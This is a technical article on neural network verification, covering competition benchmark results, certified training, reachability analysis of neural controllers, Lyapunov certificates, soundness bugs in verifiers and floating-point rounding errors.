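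The standard ACAS Xu problems no longer distinguish the best tools from one another. The extended track included two new sets of ACAS Xu problems in the organisers' new file format, which can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. On one of these sets, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

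The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT on nine benchmarks, in order of the largest network in each.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control (lsnc_relu) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
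| Photographs, 200 classes (tinyimagenet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (cifar100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

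A network's size does not determine how hard it is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, but none of the network with only 275 parameters. It solved eight problems on the smaller network, all by finding counterexamples.

VGG16, the largest network, classifies photographs. Its properties allow changes to anything from one pixel to every input value. A one-pixel change leaves nearly all of the network's early neurons fixed. The first layer applies 64 filters at each of 224 × 224 positions, which gives about 3.2 million ReLUs. Each filter reads a 3 × 3 patch, so one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 ReLUs in that layer. The other 99.98% keep their original values, though the change spreads in later layers.

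VGG16 also shows that parameter and ReLU counts are only loosely related. Its first layer has only 1,792 parameters because it reuses its filters at every position. One later layer has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the total, but only 4,096 ReLUs. Each parameter adds some multiplication to a bounding pass, whereas each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

Similar explanations apply to the other large networks in the table. The lattice networks reach 67 million parameters because their proposer packed several separate calculations into one ordinary network, which left many weights at zero. The image generators produce and assess whole pictures, but only five inputs vary: the distance to the pictured vehicle and four random values that control the scene. A verifier can repeatedly split the ranges of these five inputs, as it does for ACAS Xu.

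A network with several million parameters can be easy to verify if the region is small. In one benchmark, classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters identify objects in a room while the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems. But the regions cover only tiny camera movements. The proposers give a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees as examples, so these proofs are of little use for a robot whose camera moves by centimetres.

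Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. We can do this by hand. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [1, 3], so the neuron is always on and passes z to the next layer. For every z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

If we replace the neuron with the right-hand side, the network's outputs don't change, but both new neurons have a range of [−1, 1] and are unstable. A verifier that relaxes each one separately introduces a new error. The competition included 120 problems based on this idea, some with the original networks and some with rewritten ones. The two leading tools solved all 120, PyRAT solved 94, and Bright solved 82.

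### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition classify small colour photographs. One has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads each. Their proposers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them, and replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unchanged photographs correctly.

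Part of the difficulty comes from attention, which multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose p = q × k, with q and k both in [0, 2]. The tightest convex relaxation that uses only these ranges requires

p ≥ 0, p ≥ 2q + 2k − 4, p ≤ 2q and p ≤ 2k.

At q = k = 1 the true product is 1, but the constraints allow anything from 0 to 2. Splitting a ReLU once into "on" and "off" removes its error completely, but splitting the range of q or k only shrinks the error in the product. A verifier therefore can't reach an exact answer by working through a finite list of signs.

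Each problem allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. These rates don't measure how many photographs in general are provably robust, because the proposers had already removed photographs that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust and those for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

ACT returned "proved" on all 200. This would be a remarkable advance if correct, but the benchmark is poorly suited to confirming it. Almost no known counterexamples remain, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would probably not be penalized. ACT also returned ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result should be checked independently before 200 is treated as the state of the art.

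The sentence classifiers are the networks in the competition most closely related to chatbots. Sentence-BERT, a separate network, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden ReLUs then takes 30 numbers as input and predicts, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only this classifier, so the proofs don't cover a language model. To define the region, the proposers reworded a sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points.

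The two leading tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the classifiers had been trained against attacks. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in the box don't come from one of the rewordings.

Deployed language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and 2.3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The vision transformer is the closer comparison because GPT-3 is also a transformer, but neither ratio predicts how long a proof would take. A user can also change every word of a prompt, so the region to verify is much larger than when only a few pixels can change. In 2026, the NeuralSAT team published ZonoGPT, early work on bounding large GPT-style models, but the competition had no problems involving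 such models.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

All of these results take the network as given. If we can still choose the weights, we can train the network so that even simple bounds are tight.

Ordinary training runs the network on an example and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Interval-bound training, which Gowal and colleagues made practical in 2018, does this for a whole box of inputs:

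1. Draw a box around the training image and push it through the network with interval arithmetic.
2. Take the worst case for the label: the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every rival.
3. Calculate the loss from these scores and adjust the weights to lower it.

Interval arithmetic is fast enough to repeat for every training image. Gowal and colleagues start with a box of size zero and enlarge it gradually during training, because bounds over a large box are too wide to be useful at first.

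The small box from the running example shows what this does to the weights. Give x2 a weight v, so that z1 = x1 + v x2 and z2 = x1 − v x2, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25]. For v between 0 and 1, both neurons are on and the output is exactly 2x1, whatever v is. Ordinary training on inputs from this box therefore has no reason to change v. But interval arithmetic gives

y ≥ 2(0.5 − 0.25v) = 1 − 0.5v,

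which is 0.5 for v = 1. If training aims to raise this bound, it reduces v until it reaches 0, where the bound is 1 and exact.

With v = 0, the network computes 2 ReLU(x1) and ignores x2, which can change its output outside the box. At the input (0, 1), the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0. If x2 helped to classify inputs like that one, accuracy falls. Interval-bound training removes cancellations between neurons wherever they loosen the bound, including some that could have improved accuracy.

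Another approach is to penalise unstable neurons. The 2018 paper *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* adds this term to the loss for each neuron with bounds l and u:

−tanh(1 + l × u).

The product l × u is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive or zero when it's stable. A neuron with range [−2, 2] has a penalty of 0.995, while one with range [0.25, 1.25] has a penalty of −0.865. Training can lower the penalty by moving the first neuron's range to one side of zero. The paper reports that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster, beyond the speedup from setting many weights to zero. This penalty doesn't make the network robust, so training has to combine it with a method that does.

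### Why looser bounds can train better

Jovanović and colleagues found that training with intervals often gives higher provable robustness than training with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound rejects fewer good networks and so should reduce accuracy less. They suggest that the continuity and sensitivity of a relaxation also matter, in addition to its tightness.

Continuity means that a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump. CROWN's lower bound can jump because the slope α of its lower line drops from 1 to 0 as soon as u is smaller than |l|. On the full square of the running example, u equals |l| for both neurons, so α is 1 and the lower bound on y is −2. If we add the same bias b to both neurons, the bound is −2 + 2b as long as α stays at 1, so training that follows the gradient raises b. But lowering b to −0.01 makes u smaller than |l|, which switches α to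 0 and raises the bound to 0, so the gradient points away from a much better bound nearby. The interval lower bound is 0 on both sides of the switch.

Sensitivity is how strongly and irregularly the bound responds to changes in the weights. An interval bound consists of sums and products of weights and absolute values. A tighter bound also depends on slopes such as u/(u − l), which depend on the bounds of earlier layers, and those bounds can depend on slopes too. A small change in the weights can therefore change the final bound in ways the gradient predicts poorly. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter relaxations but found that improving one property often made another worse.

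This applies only to training. Once the weights are fixed, gradients no longer matter, and a tighter bound never proves less than a looser one. The usual approach is therefore to train with interval bounds and verify with tighter ones.

### What it costs in accuracy

Kaulen followed this approach for one of the 2026 benchmarks. He used MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted mixture of the loss from an attacked image and the loss from interval bounds. Increasing the weight on the interval loss makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

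The table shows his results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
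|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Kaulen describes these classifiers as state of the art for certified robustness. Networks trained only for accuracy commonly reach more than 95% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy is therefore at least ten percentage points lower with a guarantee against changes of 2/255, which people can hardly see, and the guarantee covers only about two thirds of the images. At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the better of his two networks has 41.89% ordinary accuracy and 28.35% certified accuracy for changes of just 1/255.

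At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrow network's, but the wide network could still be more robust, because the verifier was too slow to decide some images. If all the undecided images are robust, the true robust accuracy is 72.62% for the narrow network and 74.61% for the wide one. At 8/255, few images are undecided, so the low certified accuracies are due much more to the networks than to the verifier.

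Across six networks, including the two for TinyImageNet, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, and those 2,994 alone took almost 35 days of computing. Kaulen chose 60 problems of varying difficulty from the 60,000 runs for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With a limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck solved 33 and no other tool solved more than 20.

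## What happens when the network controls a moving system?

When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the next input. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the network's response to one sensor reading at a time. To prove that the aircraft stays clear of the intruder for the next minute, a verifier has to track the network together with a model of the aircraft's motion through every step.

### The closed loop

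Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The network, called the controller, reads x and outputs a control input u, such as an acceleration. The plant moves to a new state that depends on x and u, and the controller then reads that state. Controllers usually run at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and hold u constant in between.

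*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachable set at step k as all the states the system can be in after k steps, starting anywhere in a given initial set. The reachable set over the period is the union of the sets for steps 0 to k. The system is safe for that period exactly when this union contains no unsafe state. If the plant moves continuously, the union must also cover the moments between steps.

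Exact reachable sets quickly become unmanageable because the linear pieces multiply over time. If each polytope split into three at every step, 50 steps would produce about 7 × 10^23 polytopes. Most tools therefore enclose the reachable set at each step and use the enclosure as the input region for the next. Any excess in the enclosure enlarges the next input region and loosens the next bounds.

### How the error feeds back

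Consider a plant with one state variable, where x′ is the next state:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

The controller's output is −0.5x for every x, so the state halves at each step. Starting from [−1, 1], the true range after ten steps is about ±0.001.

Interval arithmetic gives u in [−0.5, 0.5] for the first step, which is exact. But if the verifier adds this interval to x in [−1, 1], it gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The sum allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The same error recurs at every step, so the computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 each time and reaches about ±58 after ten steps. These bounds are too loose to show that the controller is stable, even though it is.

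Linear bounds keep the connection between u and x. If x lies in [−r, r], the upper line for ReLU(−x) is (r − x)/2, and the lower line for ReLU(x) is αx. Substituting both gives

x′ ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.25(r − x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25r.

With α = 1 this is at most 0.5r, and the lower bound is −0.5r by symmetry. The first step therefore gives exactly [−0.5, 0.5], and so does every later step for its own range. Other slopes do worse:

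| Step | True range | Intervals | Lines, α = 0 | Lines, α = 1/2 | Lines, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±1 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±1 | ±0.56 | ±0.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 | ±1 | ±0.24 | ±0.031 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 | ±1 | ±0.056 | ±0.001 |

In the earlier two-input example, α = 1 gave the loosest lower bound. Here it is the only slope that gives the exact range.

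With two or more state variables, error can grow even if the bounds for each step are exact. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, and the verifier stores each reachable set as an upright box. The smallest upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide in each direction. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it in this case because it can rotate with the set.

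### Joining the network to the physics

Plants often contain curved functions such as sines and products of variables, so a tool has to enclose these as well as the ReLUs. One way is a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], for example,

sin x = x − x³/6 + an error between −0.0003 and 0.0003.

Suppose the plant computes x − sin x. Separate intervals for x and sin x give a range of about ±0.98. With the Taylor model, the two x terms cancel, leaving x³/6 plus the small error. Together these are at most 0.022 in absolute value.

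A tool can substitute the network's linear bounds into such a model. In the one-variable example, the bounds with α = 1 on the first step amount to

u = −0.75x + an error between −0.25 and 0.25.

Adding x gives x′ = 0.25x plus the same error, which is a Taylor model of degree 1. The next step substitutes this expression again, so each new state is still written in terms of the initial one. The error intervals do add up over time.

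A polynomial zonotope instead allows powers and products of the zonotope's shared noise terms. For instance, the pair (e1, e1²) describes a piece of a parabola exactly. An ordinary zonotope needs a new noise term for the square, and its smallest enclosure is the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1].

If the enclosure is still too loose, the tool can split the initial set, as in input splitting for a single network, but it must then repeat the reachability analysis over the full time horizon for each part.

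### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks. All four ran on the same 64-core server, and the organisers don't rank them. They combine the network and the plant in different ways:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and connects them to its own analysis of the plant.
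- CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN or α-CROWN and the plant with Taylor models.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax builds a larger system whose single trajectory describes the changing bounds, and uses CROWN for the network.

The cruise-control benchmark has two cars. The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the rear car starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The front car suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4 × the rear car's speed. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and runs every 0.1 seconds, so a proof has to cover 50 steps. All four tools proved the property. At the start, the gap is at least 79 and the required distance is at most about 52, which leaves some room for loose bounds.

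VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses.

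For most advisories the pilot has up to three choices, so there could be as many as 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. The tools simplified this by fixing the pilot's behaviour. The "middle" pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and the "worst" pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.12 s | proved, 0.49 s |
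| Middle pilot, 19.5 ft/s | proved, 0.22 s | proved, 0.28 s | no result | proved, 0.02 s |
| Middle pilot, 22.5 ft/s | proved, 0.13 s | proved, 0.39 s | no result | proved, 0.001 s |
| Middle pilot, 25.5 ft/s | violated, 0.07 s | violated, 0.03 s | no result | violated, under 0.001 s |
| Middle pilot, 28.5 ft/s | violated, 0.06 s | violated, 0.03 s | no result | violated, under 0.001 s |
| Worst pilot, 19.5 ft/s | proved, 0.12 s | proved, 0.27 s | no result | no result |
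| Worst pilot, 22.5 ft/s | violated, 0.06 s | violated, 0.20 s | no result | no result |
| Worst pilot, 25.5 ft/s | violated, 0.04 s | violated, 0.03 s | no result | no result |
| Worst pilot, 28.5 ft/s | violated, 0.03 s | violated, 0.04 s | no result | no result |

A violation by one permitted pilot also breaks the original property, so that property is false for the three faster descents. Whether it holds at 19.5 feet per second remains open, because the proofs cover only two of the many possible pilots. Moving closer at every step isn't necessarily the most dangerous choice, because it can also trigger a stronger advisory.

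At initial descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the chosen starting states make the property impossible for any network to satisfy. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark permits is a third of gravity. Even at that acceleration, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet from it after two seconds.

The immrax results apply to a slightly different system, because immrax models the controller as updating u continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax found a violation in its continuous version.

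### Where the closed-loop tools struggle

On the harder benchmarks, the tools had to split the initial set into many subsets or shrink it. CROWN-Reach proved that a quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there, but it used 1,024 subsets and took 3,466 seconds. CORA proved it in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

Two benchmarks are difficult for different reasons. In the first, a controller balances a pole on a cart and runs every 0.02 seconds, so error can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds of motion. CORA verified this benchmark only after reducing each initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. In the second, a spacecraft must dock under a speed limit that depends on its distance from the other craft. No tool verified this benchmark for the full initial set. CORA's simulated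 trajectories looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew uncontrollably.

Training can make a controller easier to verify, as it can with image classifiers. In one benchmark, two controllers of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

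None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers in the open-loop competition. The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts hardly changed. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach running two to four times faster on several problems.

### Bounding many steps together

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presented CLIPPER, a tool that treats the plant almost like another part of the network. It encloses each curved function in the plant between two linear bounds with adjustable slopes, much as α-CROWN does for a ReLU. It can then chain copies of the network and plant, one for each time step, into a single graph and substitute backwards through all of it.

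CLIPPER first computes a box for each step, which is fast but discards the connections between variables and between steps. If a box is too large to prove the property, CLIPPER substitutes that step's linear bounds back to the initial state. If this also fails, it splits the problem by cutting the initial set, a neuron's range, or the range of a state variable at some later step. With 96 parts in each case, allowing cuts at later steps made the volume of the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set.

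On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, it never split a neuron. The network in the simple car benchmark has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant.

Akinwande and colleagues tested 12 problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and computed reachable sets for the four problems where the property was false, for a total of ten solved problems. By the same count, CORA solved eight and immrax seven. The table covers the eight true properties, with times in seconds.

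| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | failed |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | failed |
| Simple car | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | failed |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Robot, ordinary controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | failed | failed |
| Robot, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | failed |
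| Quadrotor | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | failed | failed | failed | failed |

CORA was faster on the car and the robot, whose headings change as they move. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect is the likely reason, since CLIPPER returns each set as an axis-aligned box.

This comparison replaces continuous motion with discrete time steps, so it doesn't show that CLIPPER outperforms the other tools on the original problems. In the 2026 competition, which used continuous motion, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved seven of these eight properties, including the quadrotor's. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach to handle discrete time steps. Switching to discrete time steps can also make a true property false, as it did for the pendulum.

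CLIPPER also covers an emergency braking system that uses camera images, which a second network generates. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 needed only the simple argument that drag alone slows the car enough to stop in time, whatever the controller does. Analysing the network therefore settled at most 11 more cells, and 2,752 remain undecided.

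### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds doesn't establish what happens after that. Reachability analysis can sometimes remove this time limit. In the one-variable example, linear bounds show that every state in [−1, 1] moves into [−0.5, 0.5] in one step. Because that interval lies inside the initial set, the same argument applies at every later step, so the state stays in [−1, 1] forever.

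A certificate extends this idea to sets of other shapes. For safety, engineers use a barrier function B that is at most 0 at every initial state and above 0 at every unsafe state. If B(x) ≤ 0 always implies B(x′) ≤ 0, the system can never reach an unsafe state. B(x) = |x| − 1 works for the example if states outside [−1, 1] are unsafe.

To prove that the system also settles at a target, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere, and must decrease at every step. In the example, V(x) = |x| falls from |x| to 0.5|x|. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how to combine the controller, plant and Lyapunov function into one expression for the change in V, V(x′) − V(x), and bound it like a network's output.

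This check covers only one time step, so no error builds up. But it has to hold at every state in the region, whereas reachability analysis can start from a small set of states and follow it. A region that wide leaves many neurons unstable and makes the plant's curved functions harder to enclose, so the verifier has to divide it into small boxes. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10^12 for twelve.

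The target causes a further problem because V(x′) − V(x) is 0 there, which leaves no margin for loose bounds. In the example, linear bounds on a box [−r, r] give V(x′) − V(x) ≤ r/2, which is above 0 however small the box is. Cutting the box at x = 0 solves this because every neuron is then stable on each half and the bounds are exact. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the target for this reason. If the plant is curved, some error remains after the cut, so the verifier may also need a small tolerance. The tutorial's example code allows V to rise by less than 0.000001.

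A decreasing V isn't enough if the next state can leave the box where the verifier checked it. Older methods therefore certified only a set {V(x) < ρ} that fits inside the box, which can leave out states that also approach zero. In an example from Yang and colleagues, x′ = 0.9x in two dimensions and V is the squared distance from zero. Every state in the square [−1, 1]² stays in the square and approaches zero, but the older methods certify only the disc of radius 1. The disc covers 79% of the square, and in six dimensions the corresponding ball covers only 8% of the cube.

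Their condition allows a larger set. Every x in the box must satisfy one of two requirements:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the certified set.
- V falls by at least a fixed percentage in the next step, and x′ is still in the box.

The verifier splits the box until one requirement holds throughout each part, and a bisection search finds the largest ρ that works. Yang and colleagues used this method to certify controllers for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor that receive only some measurements of the state. A second network estimates the rest, so the verifier also has to cover every possible estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

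Splitting is practical at this size because a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, which is how *Clip-and-Verify* processed the millions of subproblems in the competition's drone-control benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore covers that approximation, and extending the proof to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

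Training can reduce the number of boxes. Shi and Li (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, split the region during training wherever the bounds are too loose, then adjust the weights to improve the bounds on the smaller parts. The verifier can later start from these smaller parts. Shi and Li report faster verification and larger certified regions than with earlier training methods, which looked for individual states that violated the condition.

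## How far can a "verified" verdict be trusted?

A network with a "verified" verdict can still fail in use. The verifier may have a bug, the computer running the network may make rounding errors that the proof doesn't cover, or the property may leave out the dangerous inputs.

### Bugs in the verifier

Anyone can expose a wrong "violated" verdict by running the network on the claimed counterexample. A wrong "proved" verdict is harder to expose because refuting it takes a counterexample, and on hard problems nobody may have one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition. The Marabou verifier reported a proof for every vision transformer problem, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's unconfirmed proofs in 2026 were on the same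 vision transformer benchmark.

Developers can test a verifier on problems whose answers they know. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, much like the earlier construction that showed verification to be hard. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution, and the correct verdict is known for each network. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly in 2025. PyRAT solved 59 and got none wrong.

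SoundnessBench applies the same idea to networks that gradient training produces. Zhou and colleagues generate random points with random labels and draw a box around each. In half of the boxes they choose a counterexample close to a corner, then train the network towards two conflicting goals:

- At the chosen counterexample, the network should give the wrong label, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.
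- Everywhere else in the boxes, it should resist attacks. Training against one attack can make an older one work again, so each step uses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.

After training, Zhou and colleagues discard every counterexample that a much stronger attack can find. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived, spread over 26 networks. The surviving counterexamples are hard to find because they lie in tiny regions. On two networks that the team measured, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction, respectively.

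Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. When they split on neurons, each tool "proved" all ten properties that had hidden counterexamples. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that both tools use to compute bounds. It always moved the window by exactly its own width, so it computed bounds for a different network whenever the windows were supposed to overlap. Because both tools relied on the same faulty code, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The developers have since fixed the bug.

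The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 of 30 such properties as verified on two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver but haven't found the exact cause.

No verifier made a false claim on the networks built only from convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. This is reassuring for ReLU verification, although a tool that rarely returns "proved" has few chances to be wrong. α,β-CROWN proved at most 45% of the ordinary problems for the simplest convolutional networks, and PyRAT 25%.

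### Errors on record at the competitions

By the stricter of two counts that Kaulen and colleagues published, the tools gave 62 incorrect or unsupported answers in the 2025 main track: 55 by SobolBox, five by NeuralSAT and two by CORA. The true number must be higher. On the 1,080 sentence-classification problems, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and found counterexamples to the other 647, while SobolBox reported proving 795. If α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are genuine, at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were false, but it received only 21 penalties on that benchmark.

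The competition also had its own version of SoundnessBench, with 50 problems that all have counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these answers under the strict count. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

The 2026 count is hard to interpret because it combines false proofs with faulty counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list 955 errors for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. Agate's developer blames a late bug that damaged its counterexample files, and the results fit this explanation. On ACAS Xu, for instance, Agate received 46 penalties, and 47 of the properties are false and therefore have counterexamples.

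### Certificates that a small program can check

Passing a test suite doesn't prove a verifier correct, for the same reason that testing doesn't prove a network safe. The verifier can, however, output a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check, so that we don't have to trust the verifier itself. A counterexample already serves as the certificate for a "violated" verdict. For a "proved" verdict, the verifier can record its tree of cases and the weights it gave to the constraints in each final case.

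Here is a certificate for "y is at most 2.5" on the full square of the running example, where a2 is the output of the second ReLU:

| Case | Constraints, with their weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1 × (a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1), 1/2 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1/2 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every combination of signs, that no weight is negative, and that each weighted sum gives the stated result. It also has to confirm that z2 lies in [−2, 2], because the upper line z2/2 + 1 depends on that range. It can do this with exact fractions and doesn't need a record of how the verifier chose the splits or the weights. A bug in the search can produce a bad certificate, but the checker will reject it.

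The checker must interpret the network correctly by itself. If it had relied on auto_LiRPA's description of average pooling, it would have accepted the false proofs.

Certificates also take up space and time. In the *Clip-and-Verify* experiments, the ACAS Xu benchmark needed about 7 million subproblems without clipping. These form a binary tree, so about half of them are final cases. If each final case needed 300 four-byte weights, the certificates would take up about 4 gigabytes. If the verifier recalculated the range of every hidden neuron in every case, the certificates would need weights for those bounds too, which could make them a few hundred times larger. The verifier could reuse the original ranges instead, but they are looser and would leave more cases to check.

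Zhou and colleagues point out another limit. Each existing certificate method is tied to one verifier and can't test the others. The competition doesn't require certificates, though its organisers called them a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

### Rounding errors in the network

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits. Consider

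f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, for x in [0.5, 1].

In exact arithmetic, f(x) = x, so the property "f(x) is at least 0.25" is true. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every input in the region, which violates the property.

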